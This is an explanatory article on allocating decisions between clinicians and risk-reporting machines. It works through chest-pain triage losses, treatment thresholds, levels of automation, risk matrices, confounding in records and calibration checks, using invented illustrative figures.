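# Allocating decisions between people and machines that report the risk of each action

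## What a system that reports risk for each action does, and who can decide

A system that reports the risk of each action lists the options in a decision and estimates how badly each is likely to turn out. It suits decisions such as which patients to recall after a screening scan, which defendants to release before trial, which reports of child abuse to investigate, and which steps an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) may take without asking. Whoever installs the system must also decide whether to leave the choice to a person, leave it to the machine, or share it between them.

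A woman of 58 arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. The physician can discharge her, observe her for some hours while repeating the blood tests, or admit her to a ward. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cost Savings from Emergency Department Chest Pain Patient Evaluation* reports that chest pain accounts for about 7.8 million emergency visits a year in the United States. Most of these patients are not having a heart attack. *Patient Stratification for Improving Acute Chest Pain Management* (Hsieh, Chu and colleagues, 2026) notes that even among patients whose pain suggests a cardiac origin, fewer than 10% have acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. A patient who has the syndrome can die if she is sent home, but keeping everyone in the hospital fills beds that sicker people need.

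### One patient and three risks

The department has a machine that reads the patient's electrocardiogram, blood results, age and history and shows the physician the risk of each action: 5.0 for discharge, 2.9 for observation and 6.2 for admission. (All the figures for this department are invented.)

An action is one of the options open in the case. An outcome is what then happens, and two outcomes are enough here: within 30 days the patient either has a serious cardiac event, such as a heart attack, or does not. A loss is a number for how bad an outcome is when the physician took a given action. The department has set a loss of 100 for an event after discharge and 0 for sending a healthy patient home. Observation carries a loss of 20 if the event comes, because staff are at hand, and 2 if it does not, for the hours and the bed; for admission the two losses are 10 and 6. The risk of an action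 is the loss to expect from taking it, given what the machine knows about the case. The machine puts this patient's probability of an event at 5%, so the sums run:

- discharge: 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0 = 5.0
- observation: 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.9
- admission: 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 6 = 6.2

Observation has the lowest risk. Admission has the highest, because 95 of every 100 such patients would occupy a ward bed they didn't need. When only one harm matters, people often leave out the losses and use "risk" to mean the probability of that harm.

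The 5% is worth acting on only if the machine's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the event happens. Of the patients given a probability of 5%, about 5 in 100 should have the event, and the hospital can test this against its own records. It cannot test the loss of 100 in the same way, because that number is a judgement about what matters. Even perfectly calibrated probabilities can still lead to bad decisions for patients if someone chose the losses carelessly.

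### What a score or a recommendation leaves out

Most chest-pain tools in use report less than this. The best known, the HEART score, dates from 2008 and adds up points for history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood). *Real-time AI prediction for major adverse cardiac events in emergency department patients* gives the original bands. Patients with 0 to 3 points had a 2.5% rate of major cardiac events, and the score's designers suggested immediate discharge for them. For patients with 4 to 6 points, the rate was 20.3% and the designers suggested observation in hospital. For patients with 7 or more, the rate was 72.7% and the designers suggested early invasive treatment.

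Cut-offs turn a single risk score into an action, and whoever set them had to weigh missed heart attacks against needless hospital stays. The cost simulation that counted the American visits also reports a pooled sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of about 50% for HEART, so the score flags nearly every patient who will have an event, along with about half of those who will not. A department short of beds might prefer a different balance, but the score alone does not show what the consequences of another cut-off would be.

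Machine learning has tended to make the single number more accurate without changing its form. *Applications of machine learning to undifferentiated chest pain in the emergency department*, a systematic review of work up to November 2020, found 23 studies, 12 of which had the diagnosis of a heart attack as their main outcome. A better estimate of that probability is useful, but two patients with the same probability can still need different care. If one of them is frail, a night in hospital exposes her to infections and falls that the other would probably avoid. Unlike a score for heart attacks, a risk for each action can reflect that difference.

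A bare recommendation has the opposite fault, because it names the action but omits the numbers. With the same losses, the machine would report the following for the 58-year-old woman and two other patients.

| Patient | Probability of an event | Risk if discharged | Risk if observed | Risk if admitted | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 58 | 5% | 5.00 | 2.90 | 6.20 | Observe |
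| Man of 45 | 2.5% | 2.50 | 2.45 | 6.10 | Observe |
| Man of 71 | 40% | 40.00 | 9.20 | 7.60 | Admit |

The woman and the younger man get the same recommendation, but his case is almost a tie because it is close to the threshold, the probability at which the best action changes (here about 2.4% between discharge and observation). A small fact that the machine lacks, such as that he has a child waiting alone at home, could reverse the recommendation. A physician who sees only "observe" for both patients cannot tell which case is close.

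The recommendation also does not show whose losses went into it. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) describes an online game with this problem. Players drilled for oil on a map, and a support system suggested where to drill next. Some versions of the system counted only the oil and ignored an environmental cost that was deducted from the player's score. The experimenters told players about the omission, so players could correct for it. A physician who sees a one-word recommendation may not be told that the software's losses leave out, say, the price of a bed.

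### Five ways to divide the authority

Decision authority is the power to make the final choice of action in a case. A machine can have none, some or all of this authority while reporting the same three numbers.

In the first arrangement, the machine informs the physician by showing the risks of the three actions, 5.0, 2.9 and 6.2, side by side. It doesn't mark any action as the expected choice. The physician picks one and enters the order.

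If the machine makes a recommendation, the screen highlights observation. The physician may still order anything, so her formal authority is unchanged. But discharging the patient now means overriding the machine's recommendation, and the hospital may want a reason for it in the record.

A machine that narrows the options takes some authority away from the physician. For the woman of 58, it might remove admission because its risk is more than twice that of observation, and leave the physician to choose between the other two actions. Or it might only block discharge when the risk of discharge exceeds some limit. Narrowing the options protects patients from a physician's worst mistakes, but if the machine wrongly removes the best action, the physician cannot restore it, whatever she has learned at the bedside. Designers can let her reopen an option by giving a written reason, which makes the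 machine's restriction a firm recommendation.

In the next arrangement, the machine acts unless vetoed. It places the order for observation and gives the physician ten minutes to cancel. A similar arrangement requires approval instead, so the machine prepares the order but nothing happens until the physician signs. In both, one person can stop one action, but they differ in what happens if she does nothing. If the physician spends those ten minutes resuscitating someone else, the 58-year-old woman waits without an order under the approval rule. Under the veto rule, the patient goes to observation on the machine's authority alone, and the record may look as if the physician had agreed.

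Finally, the machine acts alone. It orders observation, and the physician learns of the order from the record, if at all. A hospital would probably allow this only for some patients. The machine might discharge those whose probability of an event is below 1% and pass everyone else to a physician, which is called deferral. The rule that separates the two groups then matters as much as the quality of the estimates.

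Even in the last arrangement, people can keep oversight, which means monitoring the machine and being able to correct or stop it. For example, a senior physician might read a weekly list of the patients the machine discharged and be able to switch the function off. She doesn't decide any case in advance, so she is too late to help a patient already sent home, but she may protect later patients. The veto is also a form of oversight, but people use it on individual cases before the machine's decision is carried out.

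People in engineering and defence often use coarser terms. *AI Enabling Technologies* (Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues, 2019), a survey from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, distinguishes a human in the loop, who works closely with the system on the task; a human on the loop, who supervises a largely automated system; and a human out of the loop, who takes no part under normal conditions. The physician is on the loop under the veto arrangement and out of the loop when the machine acts alone. All the other arrangements count as "in the loop". This is a reason to be wary of the phrase, because it covers both a physician who chooses freely among three actions and one whose options the machine has already cut to two.

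### Levels of automation

The idea of ranking such arrangements comes from work on remote-controlled submarines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and how the operator's work changes with the degree of automation. Its scale has ten levels, from the person doing everything to the computer deciding and acting without the person. At the levels between, the computer may offer options, suggest one, carry it out if the person approves, or carry it out unless the person objects in time. The wording that later became standard ranks narrowing the options below suggesting a single one, because the narrowing is only advice. In the emergency department, narrowing belongs higher on the scale because the physician must choose from the options that remain.

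Engineers working on undersea control in those years also distinguished sharing control, where a person and a computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading control, where one hands a whole task to the other and can later take it back. A single scale blurs this distinction. A machine shares the decision with the physician if it blocks one option for every patient, and trades it if it discharges patients whose risk is below 1% and leaves the rest to the physician.

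A single number for the whole system also doesn't show which parts of the work are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and argues that designers can automate each part to a different degree. For example, a hospital could feed laboratory results and electrocardiograms straight into the machine and let it compute the risks, while the physician still chooses the action and orders it.

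The HEART score shows why the early parts of a decision deserve separate attention. Its history component depends on a clinician's judgement, and *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out* reports that miscalculated scores and disagreement between physicians are common. In that study, patients enter their own history on a computer, which automates some of the information gathering without changing who has authority over the decision. It also changes what the physician knows, since she may no longer hear the patient describe that history.

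Newer scales for AI agents come from the same tradition. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name five levels after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted these levels to classify agents that organisations build for their own use. Feng and colleagues' main claim, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, also applies to the hospital. Designers can require a very accurate machine to consult someone before every step, or let a mediocre one run unattended on simple work. High accuracy alone is therefore not enough reason to let the chest-pain machine place orders.

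### Who decides better, and how people change

The choice among these arrangements depends partly on who decides a given case better. The machine may estimate probabilities more accurately than the physician, but the physician has private information about the case that the machine lacks, such as that the patient looks grey or has played down her pain because she wants to go home. Who decides better can therefore differ from patient to patient, and an average over all patients may hide that.

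The other question is how each arrangement changes how people behave. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". If observation orders appear automatically, for example, the physician may examine the patient less closely and so have less private information on which to base a veto. She may also ignore the machine altogether. The history-taking study cites evidence that introducing risk scores can halve the rate of major cardiac events among discharged chest-pain patients, and adds that emergency departments still underuse such scores.

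Researchers call this behaviour reliance, meaning how far a person's decisions follow the machine's output. Over-reliance is following the output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Reliance can differ from trust, which is an attitude. In the oil game, Solans and colleagues measured reliance by the distance between the spot the system suggested and the spot where the player drilled. Players appropriately relied more on the more accurate systems, but their survey answers about accepting the system tracked its accuracy less well. The players had no expertise to defend and little at stake, so physicians may well behave differently, but the difference between the two measures is a good reason to measure what people do with a machine's output before asking how they feel about it.

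The two questions also interact. Suppose the machine alone would pick the best action for 90 patients in 100, and the physician alone for 85. In one hospital, the physicians' overrides correct six of the machine's ten errors but replace two of its good choices with worse ones, which gives 94. Person and machine together do better than either alone, which is called complementarity. In another hospital, with the same machine and equally skilled physicians, the overrides correct two errors but replace six good choices with worse ones. This gives 86, so the patients there would have done better if the physicians could not have overruled the machine.

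## Stating the actions, the outcomes and the losses

Counting a machine's good and bad choices assumes that somebody has already settled which action is best for each patient. The best action is the one with the lowest risk, and the sums for the 58-year-old woman follow a general formula:

risk of action a = sum over all outcomes o of P(o, if a is taken) × L(a, o)

P is the probability of the outcome and L is the loss.

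The chest-pain machine uses the same probability of a serious heart event, p, for all three actions, and accounts for the benefit of being in hospital in the losses. A designer could instead keep the loss of an event at 100 under observation too, and lower the probability of an event there. Lowering both the loss and the probability for the same benefit would count it twice.

Suppose the ward managers now think the loss of 6 for admitting a healthy patient is too low, because it is winter and people are waiting overnight on trolleys. The department raises it to 8 and leaves the other five losses unchanged.

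| Action | Loss if the event comes | Loss if it does not | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge | 100 | 0 | 100p |
| Observation | 20 | 2 | 2 + 18p |
| Admission | 10 | 8 | 8 + 2p |

The last column is the formula multiplied out. For observation, 20p + 2(1 − p) comes to 2 + 18p.

### From losses to thresholds

Discharge and observation have equal risk when 100p = 2 + 18p, so p = 2/82, or about 2.4%. Observation and admission have equal risk when 2 + 18p = 8 + 2p, so p = 6/16, or 37.5%. Discharge is therefore best below 2.4%, observation between 2.4% and 37.5%, and admission above 37.5%. The woman of 58, at 5%, still stays for observation. The man of 71, at 40%, still goes to a ward, but the risk of admission is now only slightly lower than that of observation (8.8 against 9.2).

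The same algebra works for any two actions and two outcomes. Let B be the loss that the more cautious action avoids when the disease is present, and H the extra loss it causes when the disease is absent. Caution pays when pB is larger than (1 − p)H, which means when p is above

H / (B + H) = 1 / (1 + B/H)

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives this as the classic treatment threshold of Pauker and Kassirer, where B is the net benefit of treating and H is the net harm. For the choice between discharge and observation, B is 80 and H is 2, a ratio of 40. The department has in effect agreed to observe 40 healthy patients needlessly so that one heart attack happens in the hospital instead of at home. Physicians and managers will find that trade-off easier to debate than a loss of 100 on its own. Each threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H, so doubling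 every loss in the table would change neither threshold.

Often the physician can also order a test before deciding whether to treat. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for this situation. Below the "testing" threshold the physician should withhold treatment, and above the "test-treatment" threshold she should treat without testing. The test is worth doing only between the two, where its result can change what she does. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks. Observation in the emergency department is partly a test of this kind, since the staff repeat the blood tests. It too is the best action only in the middle of the range.

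### What happens when one loss changes

| Loss changed | Discharge gives way to observation at | Observation gives way to admission at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 37.5% |
| Needless admission: 6 instead of 8 | 2.4% | 28.6% |
| Event after discharge: 200 instead of 100 | 1.1% | 37.5% |
| Event after discharge: 50 instead of 100 | 6.3% | 37.5% |
| Needless observation: 3 instead of 2 | 3.6% | 33.3% |

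A threshold depends only on the losses of the two actions it separates, so the ward managers' change did not affect patients near the bottom of the range but moved a patient at 30% from a ward bed to observation. A change to the losses for observation moves both thresholds and narrows the middle group from both sides.

If the loss for an event at home is halved, the risk of sending the 58-year-old woman home falls to 2.5, below the 2.9 for observation, so she goes home. Her heart has not changed, and the machine's 5% estimate is as accurate as before.

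### Why better prediction does not settle the losses

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, use the terms prediction and judgement to separate probabilities from losses. In prediction, a machine estimates the state of the world. In judgement, someone works out the payoff of each action in each state. Their example is a bank deciding whether to accept a card payment. If the bank knows that the payment is fraudulent, it can refuse it without working out how bad fraud is. If it is unsure, it needs to know how much it loses by turning away an honest customer and by paying a thief. Similarly, a radiology program might report that a mass in the liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign and a 33.3% chance of being malignant, but someone must still decide what a biopsy is worth in each case.

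In their model, a person chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one whose payoff depends on the state. She can learn the risky action's payoff in each state only by thinking it through, which is called judgement and takes time. Without judgement she prefers the safe action, even if she has a perfect forecast of the state, so the forecast alone has no value to her. With judgement the forecast becomes valuable, partly because she needs to think only about the state that will arise.

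Agrawal and colleagues also assume that only people can exercise judgement, which is harder to accept. A program could predict a patient's losses from her answers to a questionnaire, or from what similar patients chose. But that prediction would not determine how much her losses should count against those of the man waiting for her bed. Losses depend partly on facts, such as how many people survive a heart attack at home, but how to weigh a death against a number of nights on trolleys is a question of value that we cannot settle with more data about hearts.

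### Patients, hospitals and states that weigh errors differently

Physicians disagree on the thresholds even when given the probability. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, showed 200 American and Swiss clinicians short descriptions of patients, varied the stated probability of disease at random, and asked whether they would rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in. For acute coronary syndrome, the Americans began testing at 3.8% and the Swiss at 0.7%. By the formula, the Americans would accept about 25 needless work-ups to avoid one missed case, and the Swiss about 140. Chance could explain that gap (p = 0.107), but it is a much less likely explanation for the gap in treatment thresholds, which were 76% for the Americans and 58% for the Swiss. For influenza, the Americans began testing at 4.5% and the Swiss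 at 32%, so neither group was consistently more cautious. The researchers suggest that differences between the two health systems may be responsible. The patients were imaginary, so the figures are a rough guide to what the same physicians do at work.

Patients also differ in how heavily they weigh the harm of a treatment relative to the outcome it is meant to prevent, and Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for this. In an invented example, a drug harms 2% of those who take it and prevents 80% of the bad outcomes of a disease, and a quarter of untreated patients with the disease have such an outcome. For a patient who minds the harm and the outcome equally, the threshold is 0.02 / (0.8 × 0.25), so treatment is worthwhile once the probability of disease passes 10%. The threshold rises to 20% for a patient who minds the harm twice as much as the outcome.

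The same paper warns against applying a threshold to the wrong probability. For some conditions, such as a recurrent blood clot, the event that the drug should prevent also defines the disease. The threshold must then apply to the probability of that event, and for the same drug it is 0.02 / 0.8, or 2.5%. A physician who predicted a 5% chance of recurrence and compared it with the 10% threshold would wrongly withhold the drug. The same mistake is possible with the chest-pain table. Its p is the probability of an event, so the loss of 100 must describe an event that has happened, not the average outcome for people with heart disease.

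A state has to make a similar choice about defendants awaiting trial. Suppose one state counts jailing a defendant needlessly as half as bad as an offence committed on release. Leaving aside any harm in jailing someone who would have offended, it should detain anyone whose probability of offending if released is above one in three. A second state counts needless jailing as twice as bad as the offence, so its threshold is two in three. If the machine puts a defendant's risk at 50%, the first state should jail them and the second should release them. A state that copies another's threshold therefore also adopts its judgement of how bad needless jailing is compared with an offence.

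Different people should set different losses. Clinicians and statisticians can supply the facts about what follows each action, but the patient has the best claim to say how bad the harms to her own body would be. The hospital has to speak for the people waiting, and when the action uses state power, as jailing does, a legislature or a court should answer for the weights. The company that built the machine has the weakest claim, yet its default values will be used if nobody replaces them. *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024) divides responsibility in a similar way for spaceflight. Analysts estimate the risks of each alternative, and accountable managers decide which risks to accept. A unit may accept a "marginal" risk on its own authority but must report it to the level above.

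### What a single number hides

Adding everything into one figure makes actions comparable, and it also buries things that a decision-maker might want to see.

One of these is who bears the harm. The losses for the chest-pain patient can be split into her own and other people's. Of the 8 for a needless admission, 2 might fall on her, as boredom and a chance of infection, and 6 on the people waiting for the bed, who lose the same 6 if she does have an event. Observation might put 1 point on others whether or not the event comes. Her own expected loss is then 1 + 18p under observation and 2 + 2p if admitted, so she should prefer admission once her risk exceeds about 6%, while the department, which counts everyone's losses, would wait until 37.5%. At 10% the department would choose observation and she should prefer a ward bed. The department may well be right, but a screen that shows only the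 totals doesn't show the physician that choosing observation means asking this patient to carry a risk for the sake of others.

Expected loss is also hard to apply to catastrophes. A certain loss of 1 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million have the same expected loss, but many people would not treat them as equal. If the disaster is worse than a million, it should be assigned a higher loss, and the formula will then give it more weight. But the choice then depends on a tiny probability that can rarely be confirmed from records, multiplied by a huge loss on which people disagree. A tenfold error in either could reverse the recommendation.

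The losses also need care when some actions are irreversible. A physician can still admit an observed patient at midnight, but she may not be able to reach one who has gone home. The losses for observation should therefore account for what she will do when the second blood test comes back. If they don't, the table undervalues observation, which keeps the other actions open.

The formula also leaves out any action that nobody listed. If the department had no place to observe patients, it would choose between sending them home (100p) and admitting them (8 + 2p), and the threshold for admission would be about 8.2%. The machine would send the woman of 58 home at a risk of 5.0, which is the better of those two options, although observation would have had a risk of 2.9. A clinic appointment the next morning might be better still. Passing the case to a senior colleague is also an action, and the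 time it takes counts as a loss. Dezfuli and colleagues sensibly put the search for alternatives before any analysis of them, because better estimates cannot make up for a missing option.

### Likelihood-and-severity matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of a loss table. The matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, and each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) compares the categories used by NASA and the US military. The military standard describes likelihood in words, such as "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item". Its top severity category covers either a death or a financial loss of $10 million or more, so a death and a $10 million loss get the same severity rating, an equivalence that few users of the standard will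 have discussed.

The NASA standard they reproduce divides likelihood into five bands of 20 percentage points. The lowest runs from 0 to 20%, which puts the woman of 58, the man of 45 and a patient at 1% in the same row. The threshold between discharge and observation, at 2.4%, is also in that row, so a matrix with those bands could not help with the most common decision in the department.

Finer bands help, but they can still give very different risks the same rating. NASA Ames' *Risk Management Process Requirements* (2018) has a separate scale for human safety, on which the second-lowest band runs from one in a million to one in a thousand. Fatal accidents with probabilities of 2 in a million and 900 in a million are therefore both rated "medium". Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of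 randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%, and that they sometimes give the smaller risk the higher rating. Decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random when severe harms are rare and mild harms are common, as is often the case in hospitals.

Unlike expected losses, ratings also cannot be summed. If a department discharges 10,000 patients a year, each with a 1% risk of a heart event, every one of them may be rated "low", yet about 100 will have a heart event. And a matrix rates hazards rather than actions. A heart attack at home may be rated high, but the physician cannot tell from that rating whether observation would be better, because the harms of observation are in another cell or not in the matrix at all.

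The matrix keeps likelihood and severity separate, so a rare disaster stays visible, whereas an expected loss would blend it into the total. NASA Ames used this separation when it rated the cells for human safety. It first multiplied likelihood by consequence, then raised three cells from low to medium because the agency gives extra weight to rare, severe harms. Readers can see where that weighting was applied, even if they dispute it.

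NASA's guidance has since moved away from using the matrix to assess risk. According to Dezfuli and colleagues, the common practice of placing each risk straight into a five-by-five grid on mostly qualitative criteria "can no longer be considered valid", though managers may still use a grid to display risks that analysts have already assessed. They argue that the purpose of numbers is objectivity, since a cost that is "high" for a small project is trivial to the whole agency. They add that an analyst can always state a wide range, in answer to the usual objection that numbers imply more precision than the evidence supports. Matrices are still in official use. In May 2026 the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued a supplement under which one of its test centres identifies high risks with a matrix tied to the military standard.

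A department can consider the probability of a disaster separately and still use expected loss to choose between actions. For human spaceflight, NASA sets goals and limits for the probability of losing the crew, separately from cost and schedule. A hospital could likewise rule out discharge whenever the probability of death at home exceeds a fixed limit, then choose the remaining action with the lowest expected loss.

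## Estimating the risk of each action and checking the estimates

A fixed limit on the probability of death at home and a table of expected losses both require estimates such as how likely this patient is to have a heart event if the physician sends her home. That estimate is causal because it predicts what would happen if someone took a given action. The hospital's records show only what followed the actions physicians took, and physicians mostly sent home patients who looked well.

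### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the programs produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on the same project, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner.

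A hospital that used this rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthma patients home, away from the care that had kept them alive. The rule would suit an insurer, who wants to know how many patients die under the care they normally get. Caruana (2022) says in slides that a later model of pneumonia risk also suits insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

A model can be accurate and still make this mistake. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. On one of the project's data sets, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. The team still chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had also learned the asthma pattern,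 but the researchers could see the weight and change it. They could not tell what other patterns of this kind the neural networks had learned.

Caruana and colleagues later used 14,199 patients from the project to fit a more accurate model that people can also inspect. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, but has to guess the size of the correction because the records contain few asthma patients who were treated at home.

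### What trials, adjustment and sensitivity analysis can repair

The emergency department can make the same mistake with chest pain. Suppose hospital treatment prevents some heart events, so outcomes at home are observed only for discharged patients. Of 1,000 patients who look alike in the records, 800 look well at the bedside and 200 look grey. At home, 1% of those who look well and 10% of those who look grey would have an event. The physicians discharge 720 who look well and only 20 who look grey.

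The records then show about 9 events among 740 discharged patients, or 1.2%. If the department sent all 1,000 patients home, 28 of them, or 2.8%, would have an event. Observation is better than discharge when the risk is above 2.4%, so a department that relied on the records would wrongly discharge patients like these.

A randomised trial repairs this by choosing at random who goes home. Patients who look grey are then about equally common in both groups, as are patients with any other trait, recorded or not. But Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to randomise patients' care just to collect better data. A trial is easier to defend for patients near the threshold, where physicians disagree about which action is better. A trial also needs many patients. At an event rate of 2%, 500 discharged patients would have 10 events on average, but the count could easily be 6 or 14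 by chance.

Adjustment for confounding uses the existing records. A confounder is something that affects both the choice of action and the outcome, as looking grey does here. If nurses had recorded it, an analyst could estimate the rate at home for each kind of patient and weight the two rates by how common each kind is:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

This corrects only for recorded information. The physician's private information is a good reason to give her authority, but because it is unrecorded, it makes the records misleading. The correction also requires that physicians sometimes took each action with each kind of patient. Here the 10% is estimated from 20 people, and if physicians had discharged no grey-looking patients, we could not have estimated it from the records.

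When a confounder is missing from the records, sensitivity analysis shows how large the hidden difference must be to change the conclusion, though it doesn't remove the bias. The 1,000 patients would reach the 2.4% threshold only if the 260 whom physicians kept in had an event rate at home of about 5.8%, nearly five times that of the discharged patients. The department can ask its physicians whether a rate that high is plausible. In this example it is, because the true rate is 7.2%.

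### Accurate models whose use does harm

Even a model that ranks patients correctly can lead to worse treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, so it decides to treat only the patients with the longest expected survival. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it.

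Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of these survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with it and 20% without. (These numbers are invented.) When the centre treated everyone, 50 patients in 100 survived, but only 40 survive under the new policy. Yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the patients it ranked lowest now die more often. Anyone who monitors only the AUC will think the model has improved.

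If a model flags high-risk patients and the hospital then treats them successfully, fewer of them have the predicted event and the model's AUC falls. The hospital could then withdraw the model for poor accuracy, even though its accuracy fell only because the treatment it prompted was saving lives.

A model is calibrated when its forecasts match the observed frequencies. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model stays calibrated after a hospital starts acting on its forecasts only if the hospital treats everyone as it did before, or changes treatment only for patients to whom the change makes no difference. The proof assumes one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that used to treat everybody or nobody, so it doesn't directly provide a test for real wards. Still, accuracy after deployment is weak evidence of benefit. The researchers recommend giving the model to a random selection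 of clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. They also recommend models that predict the outcome under a stated treatment.

A forecast for a stated action can stay correct when practice changes. If a patient has a 4% chance of an event at home, that chance is still 4% after the hospital starts keeping such patients in. A forecast of what happens under usual care goes out of date when that care changes, and retraining it can repeat the asthma mistake. If the machine sent patients to a ward and they did well there, the next version may rate similar patients as safe to send home.

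### A calibration check, step by step

The department should first write down exactly what the machine is forecasting. Cen, Siderius and colleagues point out in *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores* that a "20 percent chance of rain" could mean rain for a fifth of the day, rain over a fifth of the city, or rain on 20 of 100 similar days. The department's machine forecasts the probability that a patient will have a serious heart event within 30 days if the patient goes home.

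Next, the department collects the cases of 8,000 patients whom physicians sent home before the machine was in use, choosing only cases that were not used to build it. It computes what the machine would have forecast for each patient and groups the patients by forecast. One boundary between groups should be the 2.4% threshold.

| Forecast if discharged | Patients | Average forecast | Events expected | Events that happened | Frequency |
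|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5% | 6,000 | 0.7% | 42 | 43 | 0.7% |
| 1.5% to 2.4% | 1,000 | 2.0% | 20 | 40 | 4.0% |
| 2.4% to 5% | 600 | 3.5% | 21 | 22 | 3.7% |
| 5% to 15% | 400 | 8.0% | 32 | 31 | 7.8% |

In three of the four groups, the forecast almost exactly matches the observed number of events. The patients just below the threshold had twice as many events as the machine predicted, which is very unlikely to be due to chance in a group of 1,000. In a group of 100, with 2 events expected, chance alone would produce 4 or more about one time in seven. The true gap may be wider than the table shows, because the physicians probably sent home the healthier-looking patients in each group.

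The error matters because it changes the action. For a patient with a reported risk of 2%, discharge seems to have a loss of 2.0 and observation 2.36, so the machine recommends discharge. If the probability is really 4%, discharge has a loss of 4 and observation 2 + 18 × 0.04 = 2.72. The mistake adds a loss of 1.28 per patient, which over 1,000 patients equals the loss from about 13 heart events at home. An error of the same size at 12% would add no loss, since the department should observe the patient at both 12% and 14%.

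A single summary figure can hide this problem. The most popular, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between forecast and frequency, weighted by the number of patients. In the table it is only 0.3 percentage points. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, show that it is also unstable. Suppose half of all cases have the event and a model gives every case 50%. The model is calibrated, so its error is zero. If it instead gives 50.1% to the cases that have the event and 49.9% to the rest, the error rises to almost 50 points. If the forecasts are sorted into equal-width groups, the result depends on whether the number of groups is odd or even, because that determines whether the two forecasts fall into the same group. The check is therefore worth repeating with different groupings.

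The department should then repeat the check for different kinds of patient. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 patients just below the threshold have diabetes, which can mask the usual pain of a heart attack, and that these patients had 24 of the 40 events. Their rate is 12%, while the other 800 patients had 16 events, exactly the 2% the machine forecast. Observing only the patients with diabetes brings the average loss across all 1,000 to about 2.4, against 2.72 for observing everyone. Gopalan and Hu describe a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups of people. Somebody still has to choose the groups, and small groups have few events to check the forecasts against.

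The check also needs repeating, since a new blood test or an older population can make the forecasts less accurate. Once the machine is in use, the department will send home few patients whose estimated risk is above the threshold. The department can still use its records to find patients whose risk the machine set too low, but it will learn little from them about patients kept in because the machine set their risk too high. Court records have a similar gap, because nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

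### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose the department fixes the error, so that exactly 2% of the patients given a 2% risk have an event. The forecast is now calibrated, but half of these patients may have a risk of 0.5% and the other half a risk of 3.5%. Discharging all of them gives a mean loss of 2.0. A machine that could tell the halves apart would discharge those at 0.5%, for a loss of 0.5, and observe those at 3.5%, for a loss of 2 + 18 × 0.035 = 2.63. The mean loss would fall to about 1.57, with no change in calibration.

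At the extreme, as Gopalan and Hu note, a model that gives every patient the overall average is perfectly calibrated but cannot help anyone choose between patients. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) asks whether a perfectly calibrated model is always the better one to deploy, and the example of these patients shows that it isn't. A model that gave 1% to the patients at 0.5% and 3% to those at 3.5% would be miscalibrated for both halves, but it would lead to the right action every time and so be more useful than the calibrated model that gives everyone 2%. A department comparing two models should therefore also compare the average loss from acting on each.

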